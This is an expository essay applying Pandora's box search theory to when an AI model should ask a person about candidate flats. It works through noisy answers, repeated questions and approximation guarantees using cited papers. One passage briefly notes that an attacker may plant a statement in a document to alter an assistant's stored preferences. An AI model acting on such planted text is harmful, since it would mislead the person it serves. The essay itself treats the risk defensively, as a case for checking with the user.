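Pandora's rule works because the assistant can only ask about an unasked candidate. Here, it can also recommend the candidate without asking. Suppose a ranking gave the new flat one fixed score for "ask" and another for "recommend unasked". Recommending must score higher when the incumbent is worth 10, but asking must score higher when the incumbent is worth 12. Fixed scores can't meet both requirements because they depend only on the flat. Scully and Terenin trace the failure to a property that the usual proof needs, which is that an action that is best for a candidate given some alternative must stay best when the alternative gets worse. The property fails here because asking about the new flat is best against an incumbent worth 12 but not against one worth 10.

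Using both cutoffs doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose two candidates could each be worth 10, 2 or 0, each question costs 1, and the assistant has nothing to fall back on. The probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% for the first candidate and 50%, 20% and 30% for the second. The first is better in every respect, yet the assistant should start by asking about the second and, if the answer is poor, recommend the first without asking about it. This yields 7.7 on average, against 7.62 for starting with the first. If the second candidate is instead worth 9 with probability 14/19 and otherwise 0, and asking about it costs 14/19, its reservation value is still 8 and its backup value is still 2.8. But the assistant should now start with the first candidate, which yields 7.99 on average, against 7.84 for starting with the second. Doval uses a pair of examples like this to show that the cutoffs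 omit relevant information.

### Cases with a full solution

Doval found conditions under which the problem becomes manageable again. One is that candidates with higher reservation values have lower backup values. This holds if all questions cost the same and the candidates' values have the same average but different spreads. The most uncertain candidate is then the best to ask about and the worst to recommend without asking. The assistant therefore follows Pandora's rule until one candidate is left, and then uses that candidate's two cutoffs. The same policy is optimal if all questions cost the same and the candidates' values have the same symmetric distribution around different averages that are close enough together.

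Doval also solves the case in which each candidate has two possible values, the lower value is the same for all of them, and all questions cost the same. Flats 1 and 2 fit this description. Suppose the person has no flat to fall back on. Under Pandora's rule, the assistant asks about flat 2 and, if the person dislikes it, about flat 1, for an average of 7.4. If the assistant instead skips the second question and recommends flat 1, the average rises to 8.2.

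The order can change in this case too. If flat 1 had a 60% chance of being worth 15, its reservation value would be 13.3, above flat 2's 13, and Pandora's rule would put it first. But the assistant could also recommend flat 1 without asking about it, for an average value of 9, which makes it a good fallback. Asking about flat 2 first, with flat 1 as the fallback, yields 9.8, compared with 9.44 for starting with flat 1. In general, once the best policy in this class departs from Pandora's order, it treats the candidate with the highest reservation value as a fallback worth its average and never asks about it. Computing the policy for N candidates takes at most 4N numbers.

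### What the best policy looks like, and why it is hard to find

Two groups independently found that the best policy always has a fairly simple form, which Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) describe in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* as two phases. The assistant starts with an ordered list of candidates, the last of which is the fallback, and a threshold for each step. It asks about the others in order, and if no answer passes its threshold, it recommends the fallback without asking about it. As soon as an answer passes, the assistant switches to Pandora's rule for all the remaining candidates, including the fallback, and from then on recommends only candidates it has asked about. The fallback is therefore the only candidate it can ever recommend without asking. In the two-school example, the list is B and then A, and the assistant switches if B is worth 3.

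A computer can work out the thresholds quickly once the order is known, but finding the order is hard. Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that computing the best policy is NP-hard, even if every candidate can take only the values 0, ½ and 1. They showed that a fast method for computing it would also solve the partition problem, which asks whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Computing the best policy is easy if the only possible values are 0 and 1.

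This matters less for an assistant with a short list. Weitzman's brute-force recursion still works once it includes the option of recommending a candidate without asking about it. With ten candidates, there are only 1,024 possible sets of candidates, so if each candidate has a few possible values, a computer can find the exact answer almost instantly.

### Approximations and what they guarantee

For longer lists, some policies guarantee at least a fixed share of the best possible result. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) gives the simplest. The assistant compares the expected result of Pandora's rule with the highest average among the candidates. It then follows the rule or recommends the candidate with that average unasked, whichever is better. This guarantees half of the best possible result. Any policy's result is the sum of what it gets from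 candidates it asked about, after a deduction for the questions, and what it gets from candidates it recommends unasked. Pandora's rule does at least as well as the first part, and the highest average is at least as large as the second, so the better of the two must reach half the total.

A *committing policy* does better. Before asking anything, the assistant picks at most one candidate that it will never ask about and treats it as an incumbent worth its average. It then applies Pandora's rule to the others. With n candidates there are n + 1 committing policies, and the assistant can calculate the expected result of each and choose the best. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best one gets at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, and at least 80% when there are two candidates. Beyhaghi and Cai extended the 80% guarantee to any number of candidates and any distributions, after Guha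 and colleagues had proved it in 2008 for values from a finite list. No higher guarantee is possible for committing policies. In the two-school example, the best committing policy is Pandora's rule, which reaches 97.6% of the optimum. For the flat worth 16 or 9, the best committing policy is to recommend it without asking about it, which is optimal.

An assistant can also recalculate the n + 1 plans after each answer. This can't lower the expected result, because continuing with the old plan is always one of the options.

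Approximation schemes from Beyhaghi and Cai and from Fu and colleagues can reach any chosen share of the optimum below 100%. For a fixed share, the running time grows as a power of the number of candidates, but that power rises as the share gets closer to 100%. These schemes are important as theory, but a builder would probably get more from the committing policies, which need little more than the reservation values.

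In *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, Scully and Doval (2024) have the assistant toss a weighted coin for each candidate before it asks anything. If the coin lands heads, the assistant must ask about that candidate before choosing it. If it lands tails, the assistant never asks and uses the candidate's average value. After all the tosses, it applies Pandora's rule. Each coin's weight depends only on that candidate's average value, reservation value and question cost.

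The main result is for minimizing cost, such as finding the cheapest repair when getting a quote takes effort. The expected total is at most 4/3 of the minimum, and often closer to it. Suppose each repairer is equally likely to charge 60 or 140, and getting a quote costs 10. The formula then gives a 71% chance of heads and guarantees an expected total within about 7% of the minimum.

When an assistant maximizes the value of a choice, Scully and Doval find that local hedging has a much weaker guarantee, only half of the optimum. Tossing a fair coin between never asking and always asking before choosing guarantees the same. For picking a single flat, local hedging can't beat the best committing policy, because it only chooses among such policies at random. It helps when choosing several things together, such as a set of suppliers, where there are too many committing policies to check one by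 one.

An 80% guarantee can be met without any improvement on what the person already has, because it covers the whole value of the final choice, minus a deduction for the questions asked. In the 16-or-9 example the optimum is 12.5, and 80% of that is 10, which the person would get by keeping the incumbent. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant's estimates are correct, and it applies to the average over possible answers, so a particular person can do much worse. But it describes the worst possible set of candidates, and most sets will probably lose far less than 20%.

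### Asking for information and asking for consent

Some settings do require inspection. The firm in Weitzman's example must pay for research before it can use a technology. An assistant faces something similar if the person will insist on viewing a flat before signing the lease. The viewing takes time and reveals what the flat is worth, and the assistant can't avoid it by recommending the flat without asking about it. Pandora's rule then applies again, with the viewing in place of the question.

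Consent is a different reason to ask. Suppose the incumbent is worth 10, and the assistant is 99% sure that the new flat is worth 16, and otherwise it is worth 9. An answer about the new flat would be worth only 0.01, so asking for information is pointless. But the assistant still shouldn't sign a year's lease without permission. The person has a right to decide what they are committed to, even if their answer is unlikely to change the choice.

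The two kinds of question also affect the plan differently, because the assistant needs consent only for the candidate it finally chooses. If confirming costs the person 1 whichever flat that is, it lowers the value of every plan by 1, so the best order and stopping point stay the same. Raising the cost or value of every question to make the assistant ask permission would distort its other decisions. It is simpler to let the assistant plan its questions as usual and separately forbid it to buy, book or sign anything without authority.

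One message can serve both purposes if the person looks at the flat carefully before agreeing. If they don't, a "yes" is poor evidence of how much they value it. People in the study by Zheng and colleagues often accepted recommendations that broke a requirement they had stated. An assistant that treats every acceptance as a careful judgment will overestimate how well it knows the person's preferences.

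People can also give consent in advance, for example by letting the assistant book any restaurant under £30 a head. Within that limit the assistant may choose without asking, and whether to ask about a particular restaurant depends again on what the answer would be worth.

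## When each candidate gets one noisy answer

A person can read a listing, say that the flat would suit them, and be wrong. The photographs may not reveal the noise from the bar, or the person may be tired and answer carelessly. Weitzman's model excludes such errors because opening a box shows exactly what is inside. Pandora's rule needs only one change to handle them. The assistant uses the answer to calculate the flat's expected value, rather than treating the answer as the flat's actual value.

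### The posterior mean takes the place of the value

This new estimate is the *posterior mean*. Suppose the person's answer is right 80% of the time, whether the flat is good or bad. Flat 1 is equally likely to be worth 14 or 0, so of 100 flats like it, 50 are good and 50 are bad. The person calls 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones "good". So after hearing "good", the assistant should think there is an 80% chance that the flat is worth 14, which makes it worth 11.2 on average. After hearing "bad", it should put the average at 2.8.

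Before asking, the assistant doesn't know which of these two averages it will end up with, but it knows how likely each one is. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, show that it needs nothing more. Their searcher is Weitzman's, except that opening a box gives her only a clue about the reward. She can't open the box again and she cares only about averages, so a box with a posterior mean of 11.2 is as good to her as one that certainly contains 11.2. Writing Y for the posterior mean that the answer will produce, the equation for the reservation value becomes

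E[max(Y − z, 0)] = c

Pandora's rule otherwise works as before, with the highest posterior mean so far as the value of the incumbent.

The rule is then exactly optimal if four conditions hold. First, the assistant gets only one answer per candidate, because if it could ask again, the first posterior mean would not be final. Second, the answers are independent, so the rule would no longer be exactly optimal if a bad mood lowered every rating. Third, the assistant may recommend only candidates it has asked about. Fourth, the person is risk-neutral, meaning that they value an 80% chance of 14 as highly as a certain 11.2. If the person dislikes gambles, the builder can define the units to include that dislike. The assistant also has to know how often answers are wrong, just as it has to know the chance that a flat is good.

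### The two flats when answers are right 80% of the time

For flat 1 the equation is ½ × (11.2 − z) = 1, so its reservation value falls from 12 to 9.2. The reservation value of flat 2, which has a one-in-five chance of being worth 18, falls much further, from 13 to about 5.9. Of 100 flats like it, the person correctly calls 16 good and wrongly calls another 16 good, so a flat called good is worth only 9 on average. The equation for flat 2 is therefore 0.32 × (9 − z) = 1.

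Flat 1 now comes first, but both reservation values are below the incumbent's 10, so the assistant should stop without asking. A question about flat 2 would be pointless even if it cost nothing, since neither answer could make that flat look better than the incumbent.

| Answers that are right | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Advice with an incumbent worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 13 | Ask about flat 2 first |
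| 98% | 11.7 | 11.9 | Ask about flat 2 first |
| 95% | 11.3 | 10.5 | Ask about flat 1 first |
| 90% | 10.6 | 8.6 | Ask about flat 1 only |
| 80% | 9.2 | 5.9 | Stop |

The order reverses when accuracy falls to about 97%, or one error in every thirty or forty answers. Asking about flat 1 is worthwhile only if accuracy exceeds about 86%, and asking about flat 2 only if it exceeds about 94%.

The kind of error also matters. If the person misses 20% of good flats but never calls a bad one good, the reservation values are 11.5 for flat 1 and 11.75 for flat 2. If they recognize every good flat but call 20% of bad ones good, the values are 10 and 7.2. False alarms lower the value of long shots most because most long shots are bad, so the person has many chances to mistake a bad one for a good one. A builder who can improve only one thing about a question should therefore make the drawbacks easier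 to see, for example by mentioning the five flights of stairs next to the picture of the terrace.

### Answer errors as an extra question cost

A simple result about assistants with long-term memory helps to explain these numbers. In Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, an assistant reads a statement that contradicts a preference it has on record. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document. The assistant can accept the change, reject it or ask the user. Suppose that its better guess is wrong with probability e, the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, and a question costs κ, measured as a fraction of the harm from one wrong decision. The assistant should ask when

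e > κ + ε

If the assistant's guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and the person's answers are wrong 20% of the time, a question is worth asking only if the burden of asking it is less than a tenth of the harm from a wrong decision.

The theorem assumes that the user is equally likely to err in either direction and that the assistant acts on the answer alone. An assistant can't do better by combining a single yes-or-no answer of this kind with its earlier evidence, although Hossain and colleagues suggest that it might. If the answer is more reliable than the assistant's guess, the assistant should follow it, and if it is less reliable, it can't change the decision. A more serious limit is that ε is an assumption, and Hossain and colleagues say that the theorem isn't evidence about how accurate real answers are.

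In a choice between flats, errors have to be weighted by how much they lose. With an incumbent worth 10, wrongly rejecting flat 1 loses 4 and wrongly accepting it loses 10. Since the flat is equally likely to be good or bad, an error loses 7 on average. A 20% error rate therefore adds 1.4 to the question cost, bringing the total to 2.4, which is more than the 2 that an exact answer would be worth. For flat 2, an error loses 9.6 on average because the flat is usually bad. A 20% error rate therefore adds 1.92, which exceeds the 1.6 that an exact answer would be worth even before the question cost is included.

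### Why errors never raise a reservation value

Errors pull the possible posterior means towards each other. Flat 1 could be worth 14 or 0, but its posterior mean can only be 11.2 or 2.8, which still average 7. *Persuaded Search* (2023), which models the sale of information to a searcher, uses the general result, due to Blackwell and to Rothschild and Stiglitz, that the posterior means from any signal have the same average as the true values and are no more spread out. Weitzman had shown that spreading out a box's values never lowers its reservation value, so a noisy answer can't give a box a higher reservation value than an exact answer would.

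*Delightful Exploration* (2026) contains a short proof that one noisy answer is worth no more than an exact one. Among all the cases in which the person would give the same answer, an assistant that knew the true value could accept the flat in the good cases and refuse it in the bad ones. An assistant that has only the answer must make the same choice in all of them, so it can't do better on average, whatever the incumbent is worth. The expected gain therefore drops to the question cost at the same incumbent value as with an exact answer, or at a lower one.

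The reservation value stays the same if the person confuses only values on the same side of it. Suppose flat 1 is worth either 5 or 0 when it isn't worth 14. If the person can't tell 5 from 0 but always recognizes 14, the reservation value is still 12, because the assistant would reject the flat whether it was worth 5 or 0.

If the answers are useless, a candidate's reservation value is its average minus the question cost. Flat 1's reservation value can therefore fall from 12 to as low as 6, and flat 2's from 13 to as low as 2.6. Better information raises the reservation value again. *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies sellers who decide how much a visit to their shop reveals, and finds that a seller who commits to revealing more can get buyers to visit earlier. An assistant can similarly reveal more about flat 1 by adding a floor plan or a recording of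 the street at night. If this raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the question becomes worth asking, with a net gain of 0.3 over the incumbent.

The main theorem in Sato and Shirakawa is a reason not to judge a search by its length. They consider a platform that controls what each product page reveals. One choice of information can produce every possible pattern of search, and it leaves the searcher no better off than if the pages revealed nothing. For example, suppose a person is choosing among ten flats like flat 1, with no incumbent, and must look at a flat before taking it. One page in eight reveals that the flat is worth 14, and the others leave the person with an average estimate of 6. Every reservation value is then 6, so the person is indifferent between taking the first flat and looking further. If they keep going until they find a 14, they look at 5.9 flats on average and end up with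 6 after costs, compared with almost 12 if the pages were fully informative.

When the assistant may recommend a candidate without asking about it first, errors also narrow the range of incumbent values for which asking is worthwhile. For the flat worth 16 or 9, asking was worthwhile with exact answers whenever the incumbent was worth between 11 and 14. With answers that are right 80% of the time, the posterior means are 14.6 and 10.4, and the range shrinks to between 12.4 and 12.6. Below that range, the assistant should recommend the flat without asking, and above it, the assistant should keep the incumbent.

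### Ratings on a scale

People often answer with a rating instead of "good" or "bad". The usual model treats both the flat's value and the rating error as normally distributed. Suppose that flats of some kind have mean value m and standard deviation σ, and that a rating r equals the true value plus an error that averages zero and has standard deviation s. The posterior mean is then

m + b × (r − m), where b = σ² / (σ² + s²)

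The fraction b is the share of the assistant's uncertainty, measured as variance, that the rating removes. Before the rating arrives, the posterior mean is itself normally distributed around m, with standard deviation τ = σ√b. The reservation value z solves

τ × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))] = c, where d = (z − m) / τ

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given point. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) uses the same expression to calculate the value of one noisy measurement.

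Flat 1 has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 7. The table gives results for a flat with the same mean and standard deviation but normally distributed values, at a question cost of 1.

| Standard deviation of the rating error | b | Standard deviation of the posterior mean | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 11.9 |
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 9.4 |
| 14 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 7.5 |

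With an incumbent worth 10, asking pays only if the error's standard deviation is below about 5.6, which means that b exceeds 0.61.

The equation has no closed-form solution, but z can be found numerically. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests repeatedly halving an interval. It also gives an approximation for very small costs, m + τ√(2 ln(τ/c)), which needs no search but is far off at the costs considered here. For error-free ratings, the approximation gives 20.8 instead of 11.9.

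### Why raw ratings mislead the rule

An assistant that takes answers at face value can do worse than one that never asks. At 80% accuracy, such an assistant asks about flat 2 first and expects to average 11.4. When it hears "good", it records a value of 18 and stops, although after that answer the flat is worth 9 on average and the person already has one worth 10. Its true average after costs is 8.4.

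The same thing happens with ratings, and it gets worse as the number of rated flats grows. Suppose flats are worth 9 on average, and both their true values and the rating errors have a standard deviation of 7. If the person rates three flats, the highest rating averages 17.4, but the flat that received it is worth only 13.2 on average. With ten flats, the figures are 24.2 and 16.6. The top-rated flat is usually both better than average and rated too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this effect for decision analysis in general. Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, and they correct for this by adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing.

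The formula for the posterior mean makes this correction, which statisticians call shrinkage. If the person rates the first of these flats 13 and the next one has a reservation value of 11.4, an assistant that compares those two numbers stops. But b is ½, so the posterior mean is 11, which is below 11.4, and the assistant should ask once more. The mistake loses only 0.13 on average here, because 11 and 11.4 are close.

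An assistant that ignores errors altogether would also overestimate the next flat's reservation value, at 13.9. It would therefore stop at ratings above 13.9, almost the same as the correct cutoff of 13.8. The two mistakes happen to nearly cancel in the decision to stop, but the final recommendation can still be wrong. For example, the assistant would prefer a flat rated 10.5 to the incumbent worth 10, although the flat's posterior mean is only 9.75.

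If every rating is equally noisy and all the flats come from the same group, shrinkage doesn't change their order. It still affects the decision to stop, because that depends on how good the best flat is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws a similar distinction for experiments that compare several treatments, where the best correction depends on whether the experimenter wants to pick the right treatment or to know how well the chosen one works.

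When some ratings are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change their order. *SAGE* (2026), which covers a system that repeatedly tests changes to a prompt and keeps the apparent best, shrinks each measured gain according to its own error. Suppose the person rates one flat 15 from photographs, with an error of 7, and another 14 after a viewing, with an error of 3.5. The posterior means are 12 and 13, so the assistant should recommend the second flat, despite its lower rating.

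### How consistently people answer

A builder can estimate the error rate by asking some people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each answer is right with probability a, and errors on the two days are independent, two answers agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 68% then implies 80% accuracy, the figure in the example above. For preferences that people first described as strong, agreement was 73.9%, which implies about 85% accuracy. For slight preferences it was 58.6%, which implies about 71%. Flat 1 requires 86% accuracy, or about 76% agreement, so even the strong preferences fall just short. These estimates are rough because there were so few comparisons.

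Other tasks show similar inconsistency. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Sizov, 2017), people rated film trailers several times, and only 35% of them gave a trailer the same rating every time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they repeated the task, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

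Ratings can differ because the rater's standard has changed, as well as through random error. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect). The researchers attribute the differences to the annotator becoming more critical. A builder who treated this change as random error would shrink the new ratings towards an average that no longer applied.

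People can also be consistently wrong, for example about things they haven't tried. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied users of the film site MovieLens who guessed how they would rate films they hadn't seen. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the users' later ratings. An assistant that asks a person about a flat they haven't seen gets the same kind of forecast. If the correlation were the same, b would be its square, about 0.48, and the normally distributed flat above would have a reservation value of 9.3.

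Even this is too high for an assistant that can already predict the person's taste, because it could have predicted part of the answer. When Chen and colleagues added the users' guesses to a model that already had the predictions of several recommender systems, its squared error fell by 26%. If the standard deviation of the assistant's remaining uncertainty about the flat were still 7, a b of 0.26 would lower the reservation value to 7.9. The later ratings contain errors too, so the true b is probably somewhat higher. But the guesses came from unusually willing users, since 98.8% of the site's requests for a guess went unanswered. Only 551 of the 26,020 guesses had a later rating that the researchers could use.

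## When the assistant can ask again about the same candidate

When the person's answers are noisy, the assistant can learn more by asking about the same flat again, whereas an exact answer leaves nothing more to learn. After the person calls flat 1 good, the assistant can recommend it, drop it or ask about it again. The posterior mean stands in for the flat's value when answers are noisy, but the next answer may raise or lower it.

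Repeating a question helps only if questions cost little. When answers are right 80% of the time and cost 1 each, asking about flat 1 a second time after a favourable answer brings the total gain to 1.08, which is less than the expected cost of 1.5, so the earlier advice to stop stands. Suppose instead that the assistant asks quick questions that cost 0.3 each and get right answers 70% of the time. The incumbent is still worth 10, and flat 1 is equally likely to be worth 14 or 0.

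### How the one-step test fails

One favourable answer raises the chance that flat 1 is good to 70%, which makes the flat worth 9.8 on average. The assistant would still recommend the incumbent, so a single question is worth nothing, and under the one-step test the assistant stops asking.

Two favourable answers raise the chance to 84% and the average to 11.8, 1.8 more than the incumbent. Both answers are favourable 29% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.53. The assistant asks the second question only if the first answer is favourable, which happens half the time, so the expected cost is 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45. Asking is therefore better than stopping by 0.08.

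As in the example of the two schools, the test fails because one answer can make another question more valuable. Here, a favourable first answer raises the value of the next question from 0 to 1.06.

### Valuing a plan of questions

The remedy is to value a whole plan, including the decision to stop or continue after each answer. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general problem, in which a decision-maker can either act or pay for more information at each stage. The standard method is dynamic programming, which starts from the last possible question and works backwards.

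Suppose the person will answer at most two questions about flat 1. After a favourable first answer, a second question has a 58% chance of another favourable answer, so it is worth 0.58 × 1.83 − 0.3 = 0.76. After an unfavourable first answer, the assistant should stop, because no second answer could make the flat look better than the incumbent. The first answer is favourable half the time, so the first question is worth 0.5 × 0.76 − 0.3 = 0.08.

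The same calculation works for longer plans. If the person will answer up to four questions, the best plan gains 0.11, and with no limit it gains 0.13. Most of the benefit comes from allowing a second question. With no limit, the assistant should recommend flat 1 once favourable answers outnumber unfavourable ones by three, and keep the incumbent as soon as unfavourable answers are in the majority. This plan takes 2.7 questions on average.

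A flat's reservation value can now be defined as the incumbent value at which the best plan, rather than a single question, breaks even. For flat 1, it is 9.2 if the assistant can ask one question, 10.3 if it can ask two, and 10.4 if there is no limit.

### Where to stop as evidence accumulates

Statisticians who compare simulated systems face the same problem with many more observations. In *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures*, Chick and Frazier (2012) derived the optimal procedure for comparing one uncertain alternative with a known standard. With their approach, the *economics of selection*, a statistician decides how much to sample by weighing the cost against the value of a better choice. They attribute the improvement over earlier procedures mainly to treating sampling as an option to learn more before choosing.

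*The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach* (Chick and Frazier, 2009) shows how much the one-step test can lose. In its example, the standard is worth 0, each simulation run costs 1, and the results of individual runs have a standard deviation of 100,000. The analyst starts with as much information about the system as either 1 run or 100 runs would give. The paper also includes a batch test, which continues if a batch of some size would be worth its cost.

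| Stopping rule | Runs, if initial knowledge is worth 1 run | Reward lost | Runs, if it is worth 100 runs | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 64 | – | 322 | – |
| Batch test | 29 | 0.15% | 137 | 5.5% |
| One-step test | 7 | 2.5% | 10.5 | 57% |

The one-step test does worst when the analyst already knows a lot, because a single run then rarely changes the decision, even though a few hundred runs might. An assistant with a detailed profile of the person is in a similar position, but people won't answer hundreds of questions about one flat.

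The batch test fails for flat 1. A batch of two questions costs 0.6 but gains only 0.53, and larger batches also lose money. The two-question plan is profitable only because the assistant can skip the second question after an unfavourable answer.

Chick and colleagues measure the benefit of this flexibility in another example, with the same cost and noise but initial knowledge worth 5 runs. The best fixed plan takes 207 runs, and its sampling cost plus the expected loss from choosing wrongly is 418.6. An analyst who can stop after any run takes about 119 runs on average, which lowers that total to about 195. But the number of runs varies widely, with a standard deviation of 164. An assistant that stops flexibly could likewise ask most people very few questions and a few people far too many, so a builder may also want to cap the number of questions.

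The optimal rule takes the form of a *stopping boundary*. The analyst continues as long as the posterior mean is close enough to the standard, and otherwise stops and chooses whichever is higher. Chick and Frazier give the largest gap at which it is worth continuing as

(c × s²)^(1/3) × b((s/c)^(2/3) / t)

Here c is the cost of an observation, s is the standard deviation of its error, and t is the number of observations so far plus the number it would take to match the initial knowledge. The function b has no simple formula, but the analyst needs to compute it only once for all problems of this kind. The function rises with its argument, and as t grows, the argument shrinks and the boundary narrows.

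The range of estimates in which asking again is worthwhile narrows because each new rating moves the estimate less than the one before. Suppose the assistant's estimate of a flat and the error in each rating both have a standard deviation of 7, and each request for a rating subtracts 0.3 from the payoff. The table shows how close the posterior mean must be to the incumbent for one more rating to be worthwhile.

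| Ratings so far | Standard deviation of remaining uncertainty | Largest gap at which one more rating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2.3 | None |

These figures include only the value of the next rating. The optimal boundary is at least as wide because it also includes what later ratings could add. But after eight ratings, even a plan to ask many more times can't be worthwhile, because each further rating would add less than the cost of asking for it.

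Chick and colleagues find that, because the boundary narrows, an analyst should demand stronger evidence to stop early than to stop late. A wrong choice early on could lose a lot. After many observations, two options that still look similar probably are, so choosing the wrong one loses little.

For some kinds of candidate, the boundary doesn't narrow. Flat 1 can be worth only 14 or 0, and those values stay equally far apart however many answers the assistant has heard, so the required lead stays at three. Chick and Frazier's formula also treats observations as a continuous stream, so for two or three questions, a builder should do the dynamic programming directly.

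### Choosing between several flats

With several uncertain flats, the assistant also has to decide which one to ask about next. Pandora's rule is still optimal if each flat has a fixed series of questions and the assistant may recommend a flat only after its last question. Beyhaghi and Cai describe the generalized rule for this case. Each flat has a reservation value that changes with the answers so far, and the assistant always continues with the flat with the highest current value.

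Scully and Terenin show how to compute these values backwards. Suppose the assistant must ask about flat 1 twice before recommending it. After a favourable first answer, the reservation value z solves 0.58 × (11.83 − z) = 0.3, which gives 11.3. After an unfavourable one it is 6.3. Before any question, the assistant has an even chance of reaching the favourable position, so

½ × [0.58 × (11.83 − z) − 0.3] = 0.3

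and z is 10.3. If the first answer is unfavourable, the assistant can turn to another flat and come back to flat 1 only if the others disappoint.

The rule loses its guarantee if the assistant may recommend a flat at any stage. Suppose the person will answer at most three questions about flat 1. After two favourable answers, flat 1 is worth 11.8 on average, and a third question would cost 0.3. If the next best flat is worth 10, the third question gains only 0.07, so the assistant should recommend flat 1 now. If the next best flat is worth 11, the third question gains 0.43, so the assistant should ask it. The right step for flat 1 therefore depends on the other flats, as it does when the assistant may recommend a flat without asking at all.

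*The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that an index rule stays optimal when the searcher can keep certain results from intermediate stages. Its motivating example is the training of machine-learning models, where a saved version of a model remains usable even if further training makes it worse. The theorem doesn't remove the difficulty here, because an assistant can't keep an earlier estimate in the same way. If the third answer about flat 1 is unfavourable, the flat's average falls from 11.8 to 9.8, and the assistant can't go back and recommend a flat worth 11.8.

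For a short list, the assistant can still find the exact plan. If the errors in the answers are independent, only the numbers of favourable and unfavourable answers matter. If the assistant can ask up to two yes-or-no questions about each flat, each has six possible states. Five flats then have 7,776 combinations of states, which a computer can work through almost instantly.

For longer lists, the assistant needs a heuristic. In Chick and Frazier's 2009 experiments with ten uncertain systems, an analyst who used one-step calculations to decide which system to try next and when to stop earned 146,761 on average. Basing both decisions on the best batch for a single system raised the average to 152,464. Free, perfect information would have yielded only 153,887.

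### A rough question before a detailed one

The second question can be more detailed than the first. Flat 2 has a one-in-five chance of being worth 18, and its reservation value is 13 when an exact answer costs 1. Suppose the assistant first asks, at a cost of 0.2, whether the person would consider a fifth-floor flat without a lift. Everyone who would love the flat says yes, and so do half of the others.

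A yes, which comes 60% of the time, raises the chance that the flat is good to one in three and its reservation value to 15. A no rules the flat out. Working backwards gives a reservation value of 14 before the rough question. If flat 1 is also available and an exact answer about it costs 1, the best expected result rises from 11.4 to 11.6.

This calculation assumes that the assistant always asks the rough question first. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let the searcher skip that step and open a box fully at once, as a company might invite a job candidate to an onsite interview without a video call first. The searcher must still open a box fully before choosing it. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard. Rough questions are useful for dropping candidates, but how readily the assistant should drop one depends on the alternatives.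 If they are poor, it may be better to ask the detailed question whatever the rough answer is.

Reservation values are still a good guide. In numerical experiments by Aouad and colleagues, rules based on these thresholds identified the best action in more than 92% of situations on average. A simpler kind of policy decides in advance, for each box, whether to start with the rough or the full inspection, and the best such policy came very close to the optimum. With many boxes, it was enough to choose the start with the higher threshold. For flat 2, that is the rough question, whose threshold is 14, compared with 13 for the full inspection.

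### When the second answer repeats the first mistake

All the gains from asking the same question twice depend on the errors being independent. Errors in simulation runs can be independent because each run uses new random numbers. A person who looks at the same photographs again a few minutes later may overlook the same bar, or may remember the previous answer and repeat it.

Suppose a fraction k of second answers just repeat the first, and the rest are fresh judgments that are right 70% of the time. The gain from the two-question plan for flat 1 is then 0.53 − 0.63k, as long as this is positive, and the expected cost stays at 0.45.

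| Second answers that just repeat the first | Flat 1's average after two favourable answers | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 0.53 |
| One in eight | 11.4 | 0.45 |
| One in four | 11.1 | 0.37 |
| Half | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| All | 9.8 | 0 |

If the second answer merely repeats the first more than about one time in eight, the assistant shouldn't ask about flat 1 at all. In that case the one-step test gives the right result, which is to stop.

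An assistant that wrongly assumes the errors in a person's answers are independent does more damage the more it asks. Suppose it follows the plan with no limit on questions, and the person always repeats the first answer. After three favourable answers, the assistant puts the chance that flat 1 is good at 93%, although the actual chance is still 70%. It then recommends a flat worth 9.8 instead of one worth 10. Including the cost of the questions, the person ends up 0.7 worse off on average than if the assistant had never asked.

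Ratings on a scale have the same problem. If half of the error variance comes from a mistake that the person makes every time, averaging more ratings reduces only the other half. The average of even an unlimited number of ratings is then no more accurate than the average of two ratings with independent errors.

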